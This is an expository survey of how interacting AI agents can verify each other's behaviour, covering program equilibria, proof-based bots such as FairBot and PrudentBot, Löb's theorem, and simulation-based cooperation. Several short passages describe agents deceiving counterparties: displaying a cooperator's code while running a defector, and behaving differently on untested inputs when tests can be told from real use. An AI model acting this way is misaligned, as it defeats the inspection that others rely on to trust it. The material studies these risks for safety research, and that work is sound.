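# Verifying transparency between interacting AI agents

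## What it takes for one AI agent to be transparent to another

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task with little step-by-step supervision. AI agents increasingly trade, bargain, share work and compete with one another, often on behalf of different people. An agent is transparent to its counterparty (the agent on the other side of the interaction) when the counterparty has enough true information about it, and enough computing power, to predict the actions that matter in their interaction. Human negotiators are rarely this transparent to each other, but programs might be, because they consist of text or numbers that others can read, copy and run.

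### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists the first agent's score, then the second's.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

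If the second agent is going to cooperate, the first earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second agent is going to defect, the first earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting earns 1 more in both cases, so the first agent doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The second agent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 0, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating.

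Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the dilemma by the order of the payoffs, whatever their exact values. A player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating while the other defects.

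Talking alone does not help. The first agent can announce that it will cooperate if the other does, but an agent that meant to defect would send the same message, since it loses nothing by doing so. Even an agent that meant to keep the promise could not, because it has to move before it learns what the other agent did.

Now suppose that the first agent can read the second agent's program, and is programmed to cooperate only if it establishes that the second will cooperate. Suppose also that the second agent can check this. This rules out two cells of the table. The second agent can no longer get 3 by defecting against a cooperator, because the first agent would defect too. It gets 2 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so a thoroughly selfish agent will cooperate.

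### Games between programs

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies this situation as a two-level game, in a form that the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In the upper game, called a program game, each designer submits a program. In the lower game, each program receives the other's source code, the text that specifies how that program will behave, and then picks an action, here to cooperate or to defect. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of submitted programs from which no designer can gain by changing only their own program.

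Tennenholtz's own example is a program that compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both designers submit it, both earn 2. A designer who submits anything else makes the other program defect and earns 0 at best. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium between the designers, although it is not one in the underlying game. Critch and colleagues regard this as a fairly trivial way to achieve cooperation, and it is brittle, since one extra blank line in either program would end the cooperation. Programs that cooperate after proving facts about each other are less brittle. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code makes mutual cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

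Most current AI agents run on neural networks. Their behavior depends largely on their weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, so their source code is less informative than their weights. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat weights as a program, as they do company bylaws and government constitutions.

A counterparty with white-box access can look at these internals, while one with black-box access can only send the agent inputs and see its outputs. Duclaux and colleagues point out that in most settings of practical interest, agents have only partial access to each other. For example, a company may let outsiders query its model but keep the weights private, or two agents may know little more than that they come from the same model family.

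### Five conditions for a warranted prediction

A counterparty that predicts correctly by luck had no good reason to cooperate. A prediction is warranted only if roughly five conditions hold.

| Condition | What has to be true | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The counterparty has something to examine that bears on what the agent will do. | The counterparty sees only a list of test answers, and the deal turns on a question outside the list. |
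| Tractability | The counterparty can get from that material to a prediction with the computing power and time it has. | The answer is in the code, but finding it takes a year and the deal closes tonight. |
| Authenticity | The program on display is the program that acts. | The agent hands over a cooperator's code and runs a defector. |
| Completeness | The disclosure covers everything that shapes the agent's conduct, including its inputs, tools, memory and other copies. | The code is genuine, but it reads its instructions from a file that the counterparty never saw. |
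| Persistence | The agent will still be running the disclosed program when it acts. | An update replaces the program between the inspection and the deal. |

This list is a way of sorting cases, not a result from the literature, and its categories overlap. For example, the case of the unseen file could fit equally well under access.

The list helps show how much the formal theory assumes. In Critch and colleagues' set-up, every agent carries a valid copy of its own source code, and one line of code defines the outcome of a game by running each agent on the other's source code. Four of the five conditions therefore hold by definition: the opponent receives all of the code, the code it receives is the code that runs, nothing else feeds into the decision, and there is no gap in which anyone could swap the program.

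Tractability is the question that remains open. Critch and colleagues illustrate it with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, within a fixed number of characters, that its opponent will defect. The program can read all of its opponent's code, and the opponent ignores its input and always defects. With a limit of ten characters, the program cannot write down even this very easy proof, so it cooperates and, in the payoffs above, loses 1 while its opponent gets 3. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects, and both get 0.

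Duclaux and colleagues relax the assumption about access by giving a program only a belief about which program it faces, and that belief may fit several programs equally well. They use black-box testing to show what can go wrong. If the counterparty sees only how an agent behaves on a set of test inputs, the agent can change its behaviour on every other input without anyone noticing. Testing deters this only if the agent cannot tell a test from the real interaction.

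Authenticity, completeness and persistence concern the machine and its surroundings, so a counterparty could understand the code perfectly and still learn nothing about these three properties.

### Why transparency might prevent conflict

The case for transparency as a safety measure comes mostly from the theory of war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon published an influential account of why rational states fight, even though war is costly and a settlement could in principle spare both sides that cost. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask the same question about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broadly human capabilities or better. They call a conflict costly when there is another outcome that everyone involved prefers, as with mutual defection. They argue that such conflict between rational agents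 has only a few possible causes, and transparency bears directly on two of them.

An agent may have private information that it has reason to keep to itself. Country A may attack Country B because it thinks B will probably give up without much of a fight, even though A would have settled if it had known B's resolve. B can say that it will resist, but a weak B would say so too. The same problem arises in trade. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses economist George Akerlof's example of a used car in good condition, which a buyer may refuse because they cannot rely on the seller's word about its condition.

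Verifiable disclosure can fix this, and sometimes it spreads by itself. The seller with the best car shows an inspection report, buyers start to treat silence as a bad sign, the seller with the next-best car now has a reason to show a report too, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It fails when the evidence is itself dangerous to reveal. A state that proves its strength by showing its secret weapons also shows its rival how to counter them. For such cases, Clifton and colleagues suggest conditional disclosure, in which the state reveals the information only if the other side has bound itself not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton develop that idea formally in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* and remark that earlier work on program games had neglected private information altogether.

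The other cause is the inability to make a believable promise. The classic example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a rising power is another. Country A expects B to become much stronger and is tempted to attack while it still can. B would gladly promise to compensate A later, but has no way to bind itself. Even perfect knowledge of B's present intentions wouldn't help A, because A is worried about what B will do once it is strong. A lacks what the table above calls persistence.

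According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, commitment is likely to be a problem for AI agents by default, because they can deceive and conceal their activities and because their deployers can easily create or destroy them. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory of war to conflict between humans and AI, and lists the uninterpretability of AI systems as one obstacle to each side judging the other correctly.

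Credible commitments can still lead to conflict. Two agents may each bind themselves to a demand before learning what the other has done. If the demands clash, the agents cannot avoid a fight, because both commitments are credible. Clifton and colleagues also warn that a partial improvement could make matters worse, since agents that can make more credible commitments may issue more threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, which earns more when the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data.

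Early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another. Some facts about an agent may also be impossible to summarize. For example, the only way to find out how willing an agent is to fight might be to simulate what it would do, which could take an intractable amount of computation even if both agents wanted to be transparent.

### Other ways to make a commitment believable

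Reading each other's programs is one approach among several. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys the options for a world with many powerful AI systems and no one in charge of them. She defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself. This is stricter than credibility in the usual sense, which requires only that others believe the promise, and it comes close to transparency. However, she notes that an agent could reveal its intentions truthfully but leave out a process it had set in motion earlier. She thinks it would be impossibly strict to require that agents hide no relevant context at all, and if she is right, completeness can only be a matter of degree.

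Her survey starts with mutually transparent architectures, which are agents whose designs are clear enough for others to understand. She doubts that current methods will produce them, because training in large and complex environments seems likely to produce systems as messy and opaque as human brains. A counterparty that can interpret an agent's decisions may still be unable to predict what it will do in a particular bargain. Later systems might rebuild themselves in a more legible form because transparency benefits them. Even then, a counterparty would need a lot of effort to verify that the agent had not secretly changed something in its environment beforehand.

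If agents cannot read each other, a system with much more computing power might be able to read them. Leskelä's second approach is a central arbitrator that judges whether the agents' commitments are sincere. The agents build it together so that no single one can bias it. It is unclear how much more powerful the arbitrator would need to be, and Leskelä's example is discouraging. Researchers have the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but still don't understand most of what those neurons do. The arbitrator would also have to use fewer resources than the agents gain from the deals it makes possible. A less resource-intensive variant builds on existing trust. If A can read B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of a common history, then A and C can deal through B.

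The remaining approaches rely less on understanding the agent. An agent can tie a commitment to an automatic device, as the Soviet Union did with a control system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation with minimal human involvement. Such a device is easy to understand because it is simple, but its simplicity also means that it handles surprises badly and cannot express a complicated contract. An agent can also delegate, as when a company's owners appoint a manager whose only job is to keep the firm in the market and who will therefore respond to threats differently from an owner who cares about profit. But outsiders then have to believe that the delegate really has those incentives, which raises the original problem of transparency again. Finally, agents can rely on repeated dealings, where reputation and the prospect of punishment keep them honest. Leskelä thinks this approach is weakest where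 it matters most, because if the stakes rise over time, an agent that plans to cheat at the end will behave well until then.

She judges the candidates on whether they suit a wide range of commitments, depend on a particular kind of AI, and are affordable, and finds none that clearly passes on all counts. One of her conclusions does favour transparency, which is that verification that takes effort from the other side may work better for promises than for threats. Most verification takes some such effort, and the target of a threat has little reason to help the extortionist prove that the threat is serious. The simple automatic devices are the obvious exception.

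Every approach that involves inspection faces the question of whether what is inspected is what will act. Clifton and colleagues are cautiously optimistic partly because AGIs could copy themselves and let their counterparts examine the copies until they are satisfied. When a reader asked how anyone would tell a true copy from a fake, one of the group replied that this case for optimism can be a bit overstated. They added that, to their knowledge, no paper on open-source game theory (the study of agents that read each other's code) really discusses how an agent could get sufficient evidence that it had received the other's actual code. The group had assumed that AGIs might solve the practical problems in ways that people cannot anticipate. The group member granted that AGIs might equally find new ways to deceive each other, and left open whether verification or deception would benefit more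 as agents become smarter.

An agent that shows its counterparty a conditional cooperator has an incentive to cheat, because it earns 2 if it runs that code and 3 if it runs a defector instead.

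## Programs that cooperate after proving facts about each other

Program games rule out that kind of cheating by assuming that each program receives the code the other will actually run. The remaining difficulty is predicting the other program's behavior from its code. The oldest approach avoids prediction and only compares the two programs' code. In a more flexible approach, each program proves a theorem about the other.

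### CliqueBot

Howard and McAfee each published a version of a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself before Tennenholtz did. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits all three and calls the program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. To compare another program's code with its own, CliqueBot uses quining, a technique that lets a program reconstruct its own text while it runs.

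Two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium, but a trivial difference between their texts ends the cooperation. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example. Alice writes a program that cooperates if the two programs' texts are equal and otherwise defects, while Bob writes one that defects if the texts differ and otherwise cooperates. The two rules mean the same thing, but the texts differ, so both programs defect and both players earn 0. Alice and Bob could avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but that is harder if they write their programs at different times or if the programs do much more than play this one game.

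Alice could instead give her program a list of approved texts. Barasz and colleagues find this brittle too, since Alice has to work out in advance which programs belong on the list. Looser tests of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and he thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

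### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Alice cares about what Bob's program will do, regardless of how he wrote it. Her program could run his to find out, but if his program does the same to hers, neither run finishes. Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead.

A formal proof system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check a proof line by line. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard system for reasoning about whole numbers. It can also handle statements about programs and proofs, because both are strings of symbols and any such string can be encoded as a number.

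FairBot searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if such a proof exists, and defects otherwise. Against DefectBot, a program that always defects, no such proof exists, so FairBot defects. Against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, the proof is easy, so FairBot cooperates. As long as PA is sound (it proves only true statements), FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

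When FairBot faces another FairBot, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, since both proofs could exist, and so does mutual defection, since both could be missing. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which outcome occurs.

Write ⊢ P for "PA proves P", and □P for the statement, within PA, that a proof of P exists. Löb's theorem is then:

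If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove □P → P (that P is true if PA can prove it), then PA can prove P. Someone who trusts PA will accept □P → P for every P, because they believe that whatever PA proves is true. But PA itself can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P.

If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA never proves 0 = 1, because PA can prove that 0 is not 1. This is the claim that PA is consistent. If PA could prove it, then by Löb's theorem PA could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This limit causes problems for some of the programs below.

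Löb's theorem can, though, be used to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev, and they derive it for two separate FairBots without using the fact that they behave alike. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The symbol ∧ means "and".

| Line | What PA proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
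| 1 | □B → A | FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 will. |
| 2 | □A → B | FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 will. |
| 3 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | This combines lines 1 and 2. |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of A and a proof of B. |
| 5 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | This chains line 4 to line 3. |
| 6 | A ∧ B | This applies Löb's theorem to line 5. |

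PA therefore proves that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for, and both do cooperate.

The main step is line 6, which uses Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues outline the usual argument for why the theorem holds in this kind of case. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. Logicians can construct a self-referential sentence Ψ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then C".

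1. Suppose that PA proves Ψ. Checking a proof is a routine computation, so PA can also prove that Ψ is provable. Ψ and its provability together imply C, so PA proves C.
2. If PA proves C, the programs find that proof and cooperate, so C is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if Ψ is provable, then C is true. But that is exactly what Ψ claims, so this reasoning is a proof of Ψ.
4. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so Ψ is provable. By step 3, C is true, and PA can prove it.

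The self-referring sentence provides a short argument in place of an endless chain in which FairBot 1 needs a proof that FairBot 2 has a proof that FairBot 1 has a proof, and so on.

The same argument doesn't yield mutual defection, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. It would yield mutual defection for a program that needs a proof to defect but not to cooperate, as it does for some of the examples below.

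FairBot tolerates many more differences between programs than CliqueBot does. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot whose proof system assumes PA is consistent and another whose proof system assumes PA is inconsistent. The two still cooperate, because their proof systems share enough logic for the argument above to work.

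### PrudentBot

FairBot scores 2 against CooperateBot but could score 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw. Critch and colleagues argue that it also matters for populations of programs, because programs that exploit CooperateBots could drive them out, making it harder for DefectBots to survive.

PrudentBot fixes the flaw with a second check. It cooperates only if both PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and a stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 3. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and it is unexploitable for the same reason FairBot is.

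PA+1 is PA with one extra axiom, which states that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to verify that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Showing that no such proof exists therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove about itself but PA+1 has as an axiom.

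If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it could not prove that another PrudentBot would defect against DefectBot, so it would defect against its own copies. PA+1 can prove this, so the second check succeeds. The PA+1 proof is finite, so PA can verify that it exists, even though PA can't prove its conclusion. Only the first check remains, and two PrudentBots then cooperate by the same circular argument as two FairBots.

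Barasz and colleagues also show that something like the second check is unavoidable. They study programs that act only on what they can prove about their opponent's behavior. If such a program ignores how its opponent treats third parties, it can reach mutual cooperation with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

### Searches with a limit

FairBot and PrudentBot act on whether a proof of any length exists, but no real computer can search infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues expected their results to carry over, given the right settings, to programs that only search for proofs up to some maximum length. Critch and colleagues were less sure that this had been established for all the programs in the 2014 paper, and they worked out several cases directly.

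Each of their programs considers only proofs of up to k characters. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with this limit. CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the reverse of DUPOC. In the previous section, it lost to a defector when its limit was ten characters. CIMCIC and DIMCID search for proofs of conditional statements.

| Program | It looks for a proof that | If it finds one | If it doesn't | Two copies, with large k |
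|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | the opponent will cooperate | It cooperates | It defects | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | the opponent will defect | It defects | It cooperates | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | if it cooperates, the opponent will too | It cooperates | It defects | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | if it cooperates, the opponent will defect | It defects | It cooperates | Both defect |

Critch and colleagues presented the DUPOC case in the last column to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% wrongly guessed that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and that DUPOC would defect. They usually reasoned that DUPOC would have to prove that DUPOC proves that DUPOC proves, and so on, which would never fit within the limit.

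It does fit, because of a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs that Critch published in 2019. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "DUPOC with limit k cooperates with its copy". In the simplest case, the theorem is:

If ⊢ (□ₖp[k] → p[k]) for all k above some threshold, then ⊢ p[k] for all k above some possibly higher threshold.

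The condition holds for DUPOC because if there is a proof of at most k characters that the two copies cooperate, both copies find it and cooperate. The theorem then gives one general proof that covers every sufficiently large k. This proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the space needed to write k down. Writing down a trillion takes only 13 digits, so as k grows, the limit grows far faster than the proof. Once k is large enough, the proof fits within the limit and DUPOC finds it.

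*AI cooperation in practice*, by Cousin it, had sketched the same idea informally. Its two programs look for a proof that they will both do the same thing, and both end up cooperating. The sketch goes through the proof of Löb's theorem and gives each step its own length limit, and these limits grow fast enough that each step has room for the ones before it.

By the same theorem, two CUPODs defect against each other. If there is a short proof that they defect, both find it and defect, and the theorem then implies that such a proof exists. This result is awkward because CUPOD looks like the nicer program. It cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. DUPOC cooperates with its own copies even though it defects by default.

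Transparency can destroy cooperation as well as create it. Critch and colleagues describe two institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well, but that will each defect if they can confidently predict the other's defection. If both reveal their inner workings, each may be able to make that prediction and therefore defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions that expect to become transparent should first move from policies like CUPOD's to policies like DUPOC's.

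DUPOC also gives developers a reason to write readable programs. It cooperates only if it can prove, within its limit, that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperative opponent whose code is too tangled for it to find a proof.

Programs can also cooperate this way when neither is certain that the other will cooperate. Critch and colleagues consider a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. At q = 0.95, that is 90%.

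DIMCID was designed to defect only against exploiters. It looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and defects if it finds one. Critch and colleagues gave, as an easy exercise, the claim that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this claim is false, and that for large k DIMCID defects against every program. If DIMCID defects, the statement it is trying to prove is automatically true, because its "if" part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore supply the proof it is looking for, and DIMCID would then defect. This satisfies the condition in Löb's theorem, so DIMCID defects regardless of its opponent.

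### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but they could not prove it. Although the two programs are mirror images, they might not take opposite actions, because the proof system might not treat the two actions alike. For example, if proofs about defection were slightly longer than proofs about cooperation, one program's search could succeed where the other's failed.

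Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a proof system, S, in which the symmetry is exact. S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an added axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument then takes three steps.

1. Take any proof in S and swap the two action symbols throughout. The result is still a valid proof, and it has the same length.
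2. Swapping the two actions in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD's code. By step 1, the swapped program's search succeeds exactly when the original's does. Whatever DUPOC does against CUPOD, CUPOD must therefore do the opposite against DUPOC.
3. This leaves two possible outcomes. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DUPOC must be the one that defects.

DUPOC earns 3 and CUPOD earns −1 for every limit k. The proof covers only S, and a system without this symmetry would need a different argument.

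In this result, transparency fails only because of tractability. CUPOD can read all of DUPOC's code, and DUPOC will in fact defect. CUPOD would avoid being exploited if it found a proof of this defection within k symbols, but it finds none for any value of k.

Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in Lean, a programming language whose core software verifies every step of a proof. The work came to about 159,000 lines and took about two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, but readers don't have to trust the agents, because Lean checks the proofs. Readers still have to trust the existing library of formal logic that the work builds on and ten definitions, which fix what counts as a program, a proof and a proof's length.

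### Proving that a search failed

CUPOD loses to DUPOC because DUPOC defects by default, when its search finds no proof. Proving that DUPOC will defect therefore means proving that there was no proof to find. A failed search doesn't produce evidence of its outcome, as a successful search does by finding a proof.

When a search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails, there may be no proof of at most k symbols that shows what the program does as a result. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against AntiBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

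1. Suppose that the proof exists. AntiBot finds it and cooperates, so the proof has a false conclusion. But S proves only true statements, so the proof can't exist.
2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. If every failed search came with a proof of at most k symbols about what happens next, there would be a proof of that length that AntiBot defects. Step 1 has just ruled that out.

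A proof that a search failed can need more symbols than the search itself allowed for. Nobody knows how many more it needs in general. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to an open problem in logic about consistency. For any number n, S can prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction, since this only requires checking finitely many cases. The open question is whether S can do this in about n symbols. Logicians have shown only that the proof's length is at least n raised to some small positive power.

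This gap leaves some match-ups unresolved. Duclaux and colleagues analyze twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program against its own copy. They settle 69. For the other nine, they prove what happens if the relevant proof fits within the limit and what happens if it doesn't. All nine involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, the two programs in the set that cooperate only after finding a proof about the current match.

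One of the nine pits DUPOC against a program called CupodTrollBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent's code is identical to CUPOD's, and otherwise cooperates. DUPOC's code is different, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. A human reader can see this immediately, but DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove this within k symbols, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot's own search, with the same limit, will fail. Otherwise DUPOC defects, even though CupodTrollBot cooperates.

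PrudentBot also works in practice only if proofs of failure fit within the search limit. Critch and colleagues asked whether a limited version of it exists, and Duclaux and colleagues built one that uses the same limit k for both of its checks. If proofs of failure fit within k, this version cooperates with its own copies and with DUPOC, as the unlimited version does with its copies and FairBot. If they don't fit, it defects against every program that Duclaux and colleagues tried, including its own copies. The original PrudentBot avoided this problem by using a stronger proof system for its second check. Duclaux and colleagues note that with limited searches, only the limit can be increased.

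Other results are similar whether or not proofs of failure fit. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, in which programs that earn more become more common. When they assumed that proofs of failure don't fit, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they assumed that these proofs do fit, 959 did. DUPOC was present at the end of all 1,000 runs under the first assumption, usually alongside CooperateBot and a program that copies how its opponent treats CooperateBot.

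This is encouraging, but the outcome depends on which programs are included. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that single out a particular opponent, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. One of the two defects only against DUPOC. It cooperates even with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage.

### The cost of searching, and handing over the proof

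Duclaux and colleagues established these outcomes by proving what each program would do rather than by running the programs' searches, which are finite but which they describe as computationally impractical.

The sample code in Critch and colleagues' paper is very slow because it tests every string of characters, in alphabetical order, to see whether it is a valid proof. With 100 printable characters, there are about 10²⁰ strings of up to ten characters. A computer that tested a billion strings per second would need around 3,000 years to check them all, and each extra character would multiply that time by 100. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD fails to prove that DefectBot defects, so it would still get the answer wrong after 3,000 years.

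Critch and colleagues reply that their theorems don't depend on the order in which the programs search for proofs. If the two DUPOCs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. Real proof software uses rules of thumb to try promising steps early, and Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs built this way could run on an ordinary computer. They expect that the faster the programs are, the less their implementations can differ.

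A more direct way to save the effort is for each agent to hand over a proof along with its code. The other agent then only has to check the proof, which is far easier than finding it. Software engineers have worked since the 1990s on a similar idea called proof-carrying code, a term from George Necula's doctoral thesis. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* proposes it for AI agents that want to exchange software without trusting each other. The author of a piece of code usually understands it better than the recipient does, so it makes sense for the author to write the proof. A checker then confirms that each step of the proof follows the rules.

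The recipient doesn't have to trust the sender, but it does have to require a proof of the right property. Most early work on proof-carrying code proved only that a program stays within the memory it is allowed to use, and a program can do that and still defect. A proof about the code that people write may also fail to hold for the machine code that runs, because a faulty compiler (the software that translates one into the other) can introduce errors. Engineers address this either by proving once that the compiler is correct, or by having the compiler translate the proof along with the program, so that the recipient can check the machine code directly.

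Handing over proofs works well when the theorem is about one program, but cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder because it requires a theorem about two programs. If Bob submits DUPOC, he needs a proof that Alice's program will cooperate with his program in particular. Alice can't attach that proof to her code in advance, because she hasn't seen his code. They could exchange code first, but someone would still have to search for the proof.

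Alice might try to prove something about her own program only, for example that it cooperates with any opponent that supplies a valid proof of the same kind. The phrase "of the same kind" makes this definition circular. She can make it precise with the self-reference used to prove Löb's theorem, but she can do so in many ways that differ only in wording. If Bob has chosen a different wording, Alice's program rejects his proof, and both programs defect. Alice and Bob would have to agree on the wording beforehand, as they did with CliqueBot.

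## Programs that predict by running each other

An agent can also predict another program by simulation, which means running a copy of it on the input that program will face. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prefer simulation to proofs, partly because anyone who has a large neural network can run it, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output. Simulation also treats two programs the same if they behave the same, no matter how different their code is.

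### The infinite regress and a way out

Suppose Alice's program runs Bob's program against her own and copies its action. This works well if Alice publishes her program before Bob writes his, because Bob then does best by submitting a program that cooperates. But if both submit the copying program at the same time, Alice's program starts a run of Bob's, which starts a run of Alice's, and so on, so no run ever returns an action.

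Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, gets out of the loop with one extra instruction. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, uses a small probability ε (epsilon):

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each run in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating without running the opponent. With probability 1, one of the runs eventually does this, and the chain ends. Each run above it copies the cooperation of the run below, so both programs cooperate. At ε = 0.05, the chance that the chain goes beyond 100 runs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

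Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the program, the deepest run corresponds to the first round, and only the last round is actually played.

A program that always defects gets 3 when GroundedFairBot cooperates outright and 0 otherwise, so it gets 3ε on average. A cooperator gets 2. Defecting therefore gives no advantage as long as 3ε ≤ 2, or ε ≤ 2/3.

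Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. In the standard payoffs, an agent gains 3 points if the other agent cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates itself. A program that defects against GroundedFairBot with probability q saves q points on average but loses 3(1 − ε)q, because GroundedFairBot simulates the program with probability 1 − ε and copies the result. At ε = 0.05, the program's average score is 2 − 1.85q, which is highest when q is zero.

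A smaller ε gives defectors less but makes the chain longer. Each program needs 1/ε runs on average, counting its own.

| ε | Average runs per program | Average score of a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 |

GroundedFairBot is slightly exploitable, since it loses ε on average to a constant defector. FairBot loses nothing, and the proof it needs to cooperate with its copy has a nearly fixed length. In their interview, Filan calls the long chain of runs a little wasteful. Oesterheld basically agrees, and suggests that a compiler could detect that the chain consists of one cooperation and a lot of copying, and skip straight to the answer. This would save time when the opponent's code is simple, but it requires the kind of analysis that simulation was meant to avoid.

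### Meeting other kinds of programs

If Alice submits a program that runs its opponent and Bob submits one that looks for proofs, the two programs can still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows this for GroundedFairBot and most of the proof-based programs in the previous section. The easiest case is CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. This is easy to prove about GroundedFairBot, which either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC. CIMCIC therefore finds the proof and cooperates, and so does GroundedFairBot. The argument for DUPOC is similar but needs Löb's theorem.

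PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with GroundedFairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, and GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot accepts an opponent that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This version and GroundedFairBot cooperate with each other if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 95% when ε = 0.05. A similar change would not work for CliqueBot.

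These results ignore running time. If GroundedFairBot simulates DUPOC, for example, it has to wait for DUPOC's proof search to finish.

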